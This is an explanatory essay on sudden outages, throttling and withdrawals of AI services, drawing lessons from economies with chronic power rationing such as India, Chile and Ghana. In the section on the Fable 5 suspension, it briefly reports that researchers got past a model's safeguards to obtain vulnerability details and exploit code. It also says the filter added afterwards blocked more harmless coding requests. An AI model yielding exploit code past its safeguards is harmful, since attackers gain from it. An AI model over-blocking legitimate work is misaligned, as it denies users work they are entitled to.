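# Coping with sudden cuts to AI services: lessons from economies with chronic power rationing

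## What does it mean to lose an AI service, and why compare it with power cuts?

An AI service is an artificial intelligence model that a provider runs on its own or rented computers and that people use over a network. The best known are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google). Users don't have to buy very expensive hardware, but someone else can slow the model, switch it off or fail to keep it running. On 3 February 2026, developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began getting error messages instead of code. *Claude Code was down, forcing developers to take a long coffee break* (Warren, 2026) describes them staring at their screens until Anthropic fixed the fault about 20 minutes later.

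That was an outage, an unplanned period in which a service does not respond or mostly returns errors. Throttling deliberately limits how much someone can use a service, or how fast or how well it works for them, without switching it off. In late March 2026 some heavy users of Claude ran through a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours. A withdrawal happens when a provider or a government decides to remove a service from some or all users, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, is an example.

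Some cases fall between these definitions. Claude Code got worse for about a month in spring 2026, and Anthropic eventually blamed its own engineering mistakes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). This was not an outage, because the tool kept responding. It was also only partly throttling. According to Scientific American, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, acknowledged that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks, but an engineering mistake is not a deliberate limit. That distinction might not matter to a developer whose code is broken.

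### What decides how much a cut hurts

Five features of a cut matter most: how much of the service is lost, how long the cut lasts, how much notice users get, how many suppliers fail together, and whether the supply comes back. These apply equally to water, electricity and chatbots.

The depth of a cut is the share of the supply that is lost, and it affects how people respond. For example, people put up with low water pressure but buy bottled water when the taps run dry. An AI provider can make a partial cut by moving users to a smaller model or shortening the time a model spends thinking about each question, and people with easy questions may not notice.

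The harm from an outage tends to rise in steps as the outage gets longer. A closed fridge keeps food safe for about four hours without power, so a three-hour cut does almost no harm, while an eight-hour cut can spoil the food. Anthropic's log, *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026), records a 35-minute outage on 4 February. An accountant could wait that long by taking an early lunch, but a help desk with customers on the line could not.

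With notice, people can rearrange their day. A family warned of a water cut can fill the kettle and the bath the night before. Wade Foster, who runs the automation company Zapier, had no warning when Claude Design failed just as he was finishing a presentation, Lee reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*. Some factories agree to power cuts in advance by signing an interruptible contract, which is cheaper but lets the supplier cut them off when supply is short.

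The number of suppliers that fail at once also matters, because customers can switch only if another supplier is still working. On 3 September 2026 Claude and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, began failing within ten minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed about an hour and a half later. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but a simultaneous failure of all three unusual. Nobody has shown a common cause, but as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out, that hardly helps a firm whose only plan was to switch providers. A "shared failure" is narrower than a simultaneous one, because the service and its intended backup must fail together as a result of depending on the same thing.

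Finally, an AI service may never return. A firm can wait out a temporary outage, but after a permanent withdrawal it has to rebuild whatever it had built on the missing model.

### How AI reaches a user

An AI service depends on a long chain of suppliers, and the supply can break at any point in it.

An AI service depends first on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only a handful of companies can build the factories that make memory for them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, told Scientific American that those factories have no spare capacity. When chip supply is disrupted, the chips already in data centres keep running, so users feel the shortage months later, through tighter usage limits or higher prices.

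AI chips need a lot of electricity. Anthropic projected in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. A local blackout can stop a data centre if its own generators fail to start, and so can a fire or a broken cooling system.

The model provider comes next, and may own its data centres or rent space from a cloud company. Providers cause many interruptions themselves, through software faults, underestimates of demand, or decisions to restrict someone's access. Anthropic runs its models on three families of chips, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, each with its own difficulties, according to Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*. Using all three makes the company less dependent on any one supplier but gives its engineers more systems to keep running.

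The cloud is the most concentrated part of the chain after the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold around 70% of the cloud market, according to figures cited in Duffy's *You thought Monday's internet outage was bad?*, which analyses a failure at Amazon Web Services. That failure kept some people from booking doctors' appointments or reaching their banks. Two rival AI providers may rent from the same cloud company.

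Most users see only the final application, such as a chat window, a coding tool or a support bot on a shop's website. The application's maker can go out of business or lose access to the underlying model. Anthropic, for instance, stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. AI services also depend on the internet, which some governments shut down during protests or exams. Vajjala found in *Why AI Requires a Resilient Internet* that people in countries with a higher risk of shutdowns also tended to get more of their news from chatbots, although the data cover few countries and one narrow kind of use.

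### How far reliance has gone

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's usage data in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show that people use the service more often over time and for a wider range of tasks.

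Estimates of AI use among businesses range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and 25.0% said yes in the survey period that ended on 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7% in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The payments company Ramp looks at what its own business customers buy, and 55.9% of them paid for an AI product in September. That figure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes. The highest figure is from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed people who often work at very large organisations. *AI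 adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) sets the Ramp and McKinsey figures side by side and warns against reading them as a single series.

A firm can use AI without depending on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms across four countries used AI, but that their executives spent only an hour and a half a week using it. Most such firms could probably get by without AI for a day.

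Software is the big exception, since technology companies rely on AI for much of their coding, as Duffy notes. Scientific American reports that four million developers use Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, each week. Some developers have stopped writing code themselves. During an outage in February, the startup founder Yuchen Jin admitted that he had not written a line of code in two months, NDTV reported. Firms have also built models into systems that run unsupervised. According to Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, a provider's failure stops coding assistants, the bots that sort customers' requests, and data pipelines that need a model to interpret text.

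### Load-shedding

Load-shedding is the electricity industry's name for deliberate, usually rotating power cuts that keep demand within what a grid can supply. Most people in rich countries have never lived with it, and it is not obvious why a utility would cut off some customers instead of giving everyone a bit less power.

A grid stores very little electricity. Batteries and reservoirs help, but for the most part power stations have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current. When customers draw more power than the stations put in, the machines' motion supplies the missing energy, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, protective switches disconnect power stations to save them from damage, which worsens the shortage and causes more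 stations to drop out. A whole country can lose power within minutes, and engineers may need days to restore it. Grid operators therefore cut off some customers before this happens, to keep the rest supplied.

Under a rotating schedule, the utility divides its customers into blocks, usually by neighbourhood, and switches off each block in turn for a few hours. In South Africa, the state utility, Eskom, announces a "stage" that shows how severe the cuts will be. Each stage adds roughly 1,000 megawatts to the demand Eskom has to remove, and at higher stages each block loses power more often. People look up their block on a phone app, cook early and charge their lamps. Traffic lights go out, and if the cuts are long enough, the batteries in mobile phone masts run down.

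South Africa has had periods of power rationing since 2007, and in 2023 it had cuts on most days of the year. Ghanaians call the cuts *dumsor*, "off and on", and had their worst years between 2012 and 2016. Pakistan's cuts peaked in the early 2010s, when many cities went without power for half the day and villages for longer. Some Indian states used to make factories take weekly "power holidays", though India's shortages have since shrunk a great deal.

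In Nigeria and Lebanon the cuts are often less orderly. Nigeria's grid supplies far less electricity than people want and sometimes collapses, so many homes and businesses depend on self-generation, which means making their own electricity, usually with a diesel generator or solar panels. Lebanon has rationed power since its civil war of 1975–1990. After the financial collapse of 2019, state supply fell at times to an hour or two a day, and people who could afford it bought power from the owners of neighbourhood generators.

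### Counting hours and counting losses

Providers usually state reliability as uptime, the percentage of time a service works. These percentages make services look more reliable than they are. A service with 98.95% uptime is down for about 92 hours a year.

| Uptime | Time down in a year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.05% | 83 hours | 14 minutes |
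| 98.95% | 92 hours | 15 minutes |
| 91.7% (a two-hour cut every day) | 730 hours | 2 hours |

Anthropic reported the 99.05% figure for the Claude API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model, over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) converts it to roughly 20 hours of disruption in those three months and calls it substandard for business software. That is still far less disruption than load-shedding causes, even at a mild two hours a day.

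How much a second provider helps depends on whether the two services fail independently. If they do, and each has 98.95% uptime, both will be down at once for 1.05% of 1.05% of the time, or about 58 minutes a year. The true figure could be many hours if both rent from the same cloud company, or if one fails under the load of users switching from the other. Uptime also doesn't measure throttling, so a service that has just told a customer to come back in four hours still counts as up.

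Outages of the same length can cause different financial losses, and economists who study power cuts use a few terms to analyse these losses. The value of lost load is what a user would pay to avoid losing one unit of supply. Deferral means doing the interrupted work later, which recovers part of the loss. A fallback is a weaker or more expensive substitute used while the normal supply is unavailable.

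An imaginary translation agency produces $1,000 of work an hour with the help of an AI service. A three-hour outage interrupts $3,000 of work. The staff stay late and finish $2,000 of it, at a cost of $200 in overtime, and the remaining $1,000 goes to a competitor. Deferring the work cuts the loss from $3,000 to $1,200, so the agency should be willing to pay up to $400 for each hour of outage avoided. This $400 is its value of lost load, which may be a hundred times what it pays for an hour of the service.

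Now suppose the agency keeps an office computer with an open-weight model, one that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The model is not as good as the service, but with it the agency can finish half the work on time. If the staff defer the same proportion of the rest, the loss falls to $600, not counting the cost of the computer. Whether the computer is worth buying depends on how often outages happen, just as it does for a shopkeeper in Lagos deciding whether to buy a generator.

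### The case for the comparison

AI services resemble electricity in ways that matter when supply is suddenly cut. Customers use both for all sorts of work, buy them from a few large suppliers and cannot stockpile them. New capacity takes years to build, and a supplier that builds too much is left with expensive idle equipment. Demand peaks while people are awake. When capacity runs short, suppliers often ration access instead of letting the price rise. Heim told Scientific American that AI companies currently prefer limits to higher prices so that everybody still gets some access. There is also more evidence on power cuts. ChatGPT is only four years old, and nobody has yet lived through years of rationed AI. People in economies with chronic power cuts have spent decades choosing between waiting, paying for a substitute and going without, and economists have measured what those choices cost.

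## How have AI services been cut, slowed or withdrawn so far?

Most of the AI cuts worth studying happened in 2026. Providers ran short of computing power that year and logged hundreds of technical faults. The US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and separately tried to keep the company's products out of federal agencies. Companies also closed products and dropped customers for business reasons, as they had for years.

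### The shortage of early 2026

Demand for AI grew faster than companies could install chips. Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting. Much of the growth came from agents, programs that work through long tasks by themselves and use far more tokens than a conversation does. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026.

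The companies could not simply rent more chips. From February to April, nobody could get an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, on demand, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One-year contracts for the same chip rose from about $1.50–2.05 an hour in January to $2.10–2.70 in April. The rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. Customers had already booked every cluster due to start up before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Six months earlier, most people watching this market had expected rents to fall steeply.

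Claude's users noticed outages first. The Claude API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which meant about 23 hours of downtime, and some business customers left. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model but moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. Anthropic and the coding tool Windsurf then changed their usage limits in March. GitHub announced caps on its Copilot coding assistant on 10 April, and anyone who hit one had to wait or pick another model.

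In late March OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, entirely, partly to free computing power for coding and business tools. The app and website were to go offline on 26 April and the API in September, giving app users about a month to save their work and developers about half a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for computing capacity and that the company was shelving projects for lack of it.

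It is hard to tell how much the shortage contributed to Claude's problems in the spring. Anthropic blamed its own engineering mistakes for the month when Claude Code got worse, and outsiders can have trouble telling an overloaded system from a badly configured one.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent computing power from SpaceX. The same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code and stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. A country short of electricity can rarely add supply this quickly, because it would need a neighbour with a large idle power station and the lines to carry the current.

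The deal also meant that Anthropic was renting computing power from a competitor, SpaceX. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reported that either side can also end the contract on 90 days' notice.

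By December the shortage had eased, at least for some buyers. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who described AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers they had leased but did not need. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Musk, whose company rents out chips, said only the smaller deployments were getting cheaper and tightly connected clusters cost more than before.

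Renting chips is still expensive. In late November an hour on an H200 cost $6.53, more than an hour on the newer Blackwell cost in April. Users have not felt this directly, because Anthropic nearly halved its prices per token between late August and November while chip rents were rising. I would not count on that lasting through another jump in demand like the one in early 2026.

### How often the services break

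OpenAI reported that ChatGPT worked 99.64% of the time in the 90 days to early September 2026, which means just under eight hours of downtime, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Anthropic reported 99.4% for the Claude website, or about 13 hours of downtime, and 99.5% for the API, or about 11 hours. The API was down for half as long as in the worst part of the spring.

Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History*, a monthly tally of OpenAI's incident notices, shows a far worse record. OpenAI had at least one notice open for 930 of the 2,208 hours from June to August, or 42% of the time. Both figures can be right. Pingoru counts an hour if any notice is open, however minor the fault, and one notice in October concerned only errors with large PDF files in a single API. OpenAI's percentage is an average across all its users and models, so a fault that seriously disrupts a few users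 for an afternoon barely lowers it.

Even so, the companies' own percentages are not entirely reliable. OpenAI listed Codex at 100% for those 90 days, although it had logged almost two hours of elevated errors affecting Codex the day before Notebookcheck looked up the figure. Comparisons between providers are also shaky, because a clean record may mean that a service never failed or that the company posted fewer notices. According to IsDown's *AI systems status report February 2026* (2026), Anthropic logged 55 incidents that month, lasting five hours on average, while OpenAI logged 23 and xAI none.

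The best evidence on causes is *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a Microsoft study of 156 serious incidents in the systems that run the company's large language models. About 60% of the failures were in the inference engine, the software that runs a model to produce answers, and about 40% of those were timeouts, requests that expired because they took too long. Automatic monitors caught roughly three-quarters of the incidents. Only 28% needed an emergency software fix, and engineers resolved many of the others by sending traffic elsewhere, rebalancing the load between machines or adding capacity. Those remedies work best with spare machines, so a provider that is short of chips probably takes longer to recover from an ordinary fault.

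A small failure can also disrupt several services. In July 2026 OpenAI lost one regional copy of its identity database, which reduced the system's capacity and made its caches (stores of recently used data) less effective. This disrupted ChatGPT, Codex, voice conversations and file handling, according to *OpenAI*, an analysis by ilert, which sells incident-management software. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that by 25 July OpenAI had had four incidents in four days.

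Two outages in late November, both without warning to users, are more typical. On 23 November Claude began returning errors at 09:50 UTC. Anthropic found the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes later, but IsAIDownNow did not detect normal service again until 11:08 (*Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). The errors affected everything from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, to Mythos, its most powerful, so switching to a simpler Claude model would not necessarily have avoided them. Two days later some ChatGPT users had trouble for four hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

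### 3 September 2026

The overlapping failures of 3 September hit three of the four biggest AI services.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, fixed at 15:17; none for the errors that continued |

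Anthropic had already had a 19-minute fault with one model, Sonnet 5, earlier that day. Sonnet 5 was not on the company's list of models affected by the longer outage, so some Claude users may have been able to switch to it. Google reported no incident with Gemini, although about 500 people complained about it on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports. Complaints about ChatGPT in the US peaked at more than 35,000, compared with 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. ChatGPT had the shortest outage of the three, but it has far more users.

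The Memphis data centre seems the most likely source of the Claude failure. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing power at Colossus 1, one of the company's data centres. The start times of the Claude and Grok failures are also consistent with a shared cause. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic has not said whether its trouble was connected to Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

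The events in Memphis do not explain ChatGPT's failure an hour and a quarter later. One theory is that people who could not reach Claude or Grok turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's routing error neither confirms nor rules this out. Another theory is that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a fault, but Notebookcheck found no such event in Azure's public history. Amazon and Google also reported no cloud failures that day, and Cloudflare, which carries a lot of the world's web traffic, told ITPro that its services were running normally.

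Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no confirmed common cause either, and Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without one, businesses cannot work out how likely a repeat is. A firm needs to know that likelihood when deciding whether to pay for a second provider. If Claude and Grok failed because they shared a building, pairing Claude with a provider that rents elsewhere would solve most of the problem. If ChatGPT failed because users of the other services overloaded it, the firm would need a backup that other users can't overload, such as a model on its own computer.

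### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Such directives normally restrict what a company may sell abroad.

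The directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans. A utility has the same problem when it needs to disconnect one customer but can only switch off the whole street.

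Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company complied but objected that the flaw was minor, and later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it named the rival models it tested, so others can check its claim.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after a 19-day absence. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms.

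Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, an older model, and the user got a notice.

Anthropic apologised for the disruption but gave no figures for lost work or lost customers in either of its statements. The damage was probably small for most users, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few firms could have built anything important on it in that time, and users still had the model they had been using the week before. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would break many finished products. The organisations that had Mythos 5 were worse off, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding software vulnerabilities.

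A future order might hit foreigners harder and Americans less. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar directive without cutting off American users. The cut would be smaller, but it would spare the people most likely to complain to Washington.

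### When a government bars itself

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government told its own people not to buy from the company, although Anthropic was willing to sell. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work.

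In late February 2026 President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. The State Department moved its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. Chatbots are among the easiest tools to switch because staff can keep using the same interface. Replacing Claude takes longer where engineers have built and tested software around it, which is presumably why some agencies were given six months.

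Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

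The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every customer of an AI service faces some form of that risk.

### Retired models and unwanted customers

Providers retire models regularly, partly because an old model takes up chips that could run a new one. A firm whose software relies on the old model then has to test everything again, even if the replacement is better. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

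Consumers have had less notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. After an outcry, it restored the model for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice.

A provider can also drop a particular customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's users could still choose models from other providers. The sale to OpenAI fell through, another company made the purchase in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

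Whole countries can lose a service too. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their access to its API from 9 July, and Chinese AI companies quickly offered to take them on as customers. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. Governments can also cut off the computing power that AI services run on. New US rules in late 2026 stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, where they had been renting computing power, Parekh reports.

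### The cases compared

The table describes each case by the five features that determine how much harm a cut does. The cuts that came without notice ended within three weeks, while the permanent ones gave people at least two weeks to prepare. With so few cases this could be chance, but it makes sense, because a company can choose the date of a permanent closure but not the timing of a fault or a government order.

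| Case | How much users lost | How long | Notice | Did other suppliers fail too? | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, spring 2026 | About 1% of the time, plus tighter limits | About three months | None for outages | No, but several tightened their limits | Yes; limits doubled in May |
| Sora, 2026 | The whole product | Permanent | One month for the app, about six for the API | No | No |
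| 3 September 2026 | Many requests failed | Two to four hours | None | Yes, three together; Gemini stayed up | Yes, the same day |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The newest model; older ones still worked | 19 days | None | No | Yes, with a stricter filter |
| Claude in US agencies, 2026 | All Anthropic products | Unresolved in early December | Up to six months | No | Depends on the courts |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | One model among several | Permanent | Two weeks | No | No |
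| Windsurf, 2025 | Most direct access to Claude | About six weeks | Under five days | No | Yes, under a new owner |
| OpenAI's API in China, 2024 | The whole service | Permanent | About two weeks | No | No |

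## How much output do firms lose when electricity is rationed?

Anthropic gave no figures for the work its customers lost while Fable 5 was unavailable, but factories' losses from electricity shortages are much better documented. In India, probably the best-studied case, shortages cost the average factory between 5% and 10% of its revenue. A small workshop without a generator can lose far more than a large plant with one.

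Figures like this are hard to get because the obvious method, comparing places that have many power cuts with places that have few, gives the wrong answer. Suppose one town grows by 8% a year, and its new factories and air conditioners overload the local grid, causing cuts every day. Another town grows by 2% a year and has power to spare. A researcher comparing the two would associate power cuts with six extra percentage points of growth.

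The same comparison can also make cuts look more harmful than they are. Lashitew (2026) points out in *When the Lights Go Out* that a local government that keeps the power on is probably also better at running other services, so firms in towns with many cuts may be struggling for reasons that have little to do with electricity. On the other hand, firms that depend heavily on power may move to places with good supply. This leaves less vulnerable firms where cuts are most common, which makes the cuts look less harmful than they are.

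Estimates of lost output can also be far too low when grid operators reconnect the most valuable districts first. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026), in *Zero Energy Day*, studied the blackout that hit more than 90% of Chile's population on 25 February 2025. In a simple comparison of districts, each extra percentage point of electricity lost went with a 0.1% fall in sales, too small to distinguish from zero. When they used only differences that came from engineering, such as a district's distance from the region where the grid failed and how fast nearby power stations could restart, the estimated fall rose to 1.9%, though with a wide margin of error.

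### What India's dams revealed

*How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) uses changes in hydroelectric generation to separate the effect of shortages on factories from the effect of factories on shortages, since booming factories can cause power cuts. In a year when little water reaches the dams, a state that relies on them generates less electricity and has worse shortages, regardless of how well its factories are doing.

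The method first measures how much shortages worsen when hydroelectric supply falls. It then measures how much factories' revenue changes with only the part of the shortages due to changes in hydroelectric supply. If a dry year adds two percentage points to the shortage and factories' revenue falls 2% as a result, each point of shortage costs them about 1% of revenue.

This works only if the water affects factories through electricity alone. A drought also makes farmers poorer, and poor farmers buy fewer factory goods, so the comparison has to allow for local rainfall. It helps that a dam can run low because of poor rain in distant mountains while the fields around the factories get plenty.

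India's average reported shortage was about 7% of the electricity that customers wanted. Allcott and colleagues estimate that, at that level, the average plant lost 5–10% of its revenue and a similar share of its producer surplus, which is roughly revenue minus the costs that vary with output. The shortage figures rely on official estimates of what people would have used if they could, so they are partly guesswork. The result is still easy to believe, since it means factories lose output roughly in proportion to the electricity they don't get.

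Productivity fell much less than revenue. Economists measure productivity as output relative to the labour, machines and materials used to produce it. A weaving mill that stops on Tuesday produces no cloth that day, but it can use the yarn later. It wastes only what it can't store, mainly its workers' time and the use of its looms.

If power cuts stop a plant for a share *d* of its hours, and materials account for a share *m* of what goes into its output, productivity falls by about *d* × (1 − *m*). With 7% of hours lost and materials at two-thirds, that is 7% × 1/3, or about 2.3%. Even a small fall in productivity can mean a painful loss for the owner, who still has to pay wages and rent.

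The researchers also built a model of a factory to simulate other conditions. *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Productivity?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2014), an earlier draft, describes the model's structure. Each unit of output needs a fixed amount of electricity, so a plant without power makes nothing, but plants can substitute labour, machines and materials for one another. The draft estimates an average output loss of about 5%, the low end of the published range, and much larger losses in plants without generators.

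Shortages hurt plants without generators more than plants with them. A plant without a generator that stops for 7% of its hours loses about 7% of its output. If electricity is 5% of a plant's costs and generator power costs three times as much as grid power, running a generator for 7% of the hours raises total costs by only 0.7%. Generators cost large plants less per unit of power, so shortages shift the industry towards large firms. Lashitew, summarising the Indian results, reports that the share of variable profits lost was two to three times as large for small plants as for larger ones.

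The simulations also suggest that interruptible contracts could substantially reduce the damage, because plants that lose little from a cut could volunteer for one.

### A workshop that loses six hours a week

Imagine a furniture workshop that runs 50 hours a week and sells $100 of furniture for each hour it works. Wood and varnish cost $60 an hour, wages $20 an hour, and rent and machines $500 a week. Its profit is $500 a week. Then the utility starts cutting the workshop's power for six hours a week.

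| | No cuts | Six hours lost | Four hours made up at overtime rates | Four hours made up at normal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of production | 50 | 44 | 48 | 48 |
| Revenue | $5,000 | $4,400 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Materials | $3,000 | $2,640 | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Wages | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,120 | $960 |
| Rent and machines | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Profit | $500 | $260 | $300 | $460 |

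Without deferral, the workshop loses 12% of its revenue but 48% of its profit, because wood is the only cost that falls. With materials at 60% of revenue, the formula above gives a 4.8% fall in productivity. All three figures are for the same six hours, so the size of the loss a study reports depends heavily on which measure it uses.

Deferring work recovers less of the lost profit than of the lost revenue. If the staff stand idle during the cuts and then work four extra hours at time and a half, the owner keeps $10 from each extra hour after paying for materials and overtime. The workshop recovers two-thirds of the lost revenue but only a sixth of the lost profit.

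The last column shows the effect of advance notice when the power supply is just as bad. If the owner knows when the cuts will come, the staff can stay at home for those six hours and work four other hours at normal pay. Profit falls by 8%, and the workers lose $40 in wages in total.

A cut without warning can also ruin whatever is in the machine. If three cuts a week each spoil $30 of wood and varnish, the workshop loses another $90 a week, which is more than it gained by paying overtime. Firms that use ovens, furnaces or dyeing vats lose material in the same way, but on a larger scale.

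### How much do people really make up?

Chile's blackout began at 3:16 in the afternoon, and most customers did not get their power back until around midnight. Gonzales and colleagues used data on nearly all of the country's card payments to track how sales fell and recovered. Card sales dropped by 34.7% that day. Over the next four days, businesses made up sales worth 16.9% of a normal day, leaving a net loss of about 18% of a normal day's sales. Sales records from the tax authority gave similar results.

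| What people were buying | Fall on the day | Made up in the next four days | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60% | 52% | 8.5% |
| Supermarket goods | 25% | 9.8% | 15.5% |
| All card sales | 34.7% | 16.9% | 17.8% |

People can put off buying a car for a few days, but a family that makes do with what is in the cupboard one night doesn't eat two dinners the next. Department stores and clothes shops also recovered little of their lost sales, although their customers could easily have come back, perhaps because many of those purchases would have been made on impulse.

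These figures measure sales, and a mine or factory that stopped for nine hours might show a different pattern. Chile's blackout was also a single event in a country with a good grid, and firms can make up a lost afternoon much more easily when they have power the next afternoon.

In *Lights Off, Lights On*, Hardy and McCasland (2016) followed 343 garment makers in Hohoe, Ghana, for seven weeks in March and April 2015, near the worst of *dumsor*, the country's power crisis. Most ran tiny businesses that sewed clothes to order, often with a mix of electric and hand- or foot-powered machines. They reported blackouts on 31% of days.

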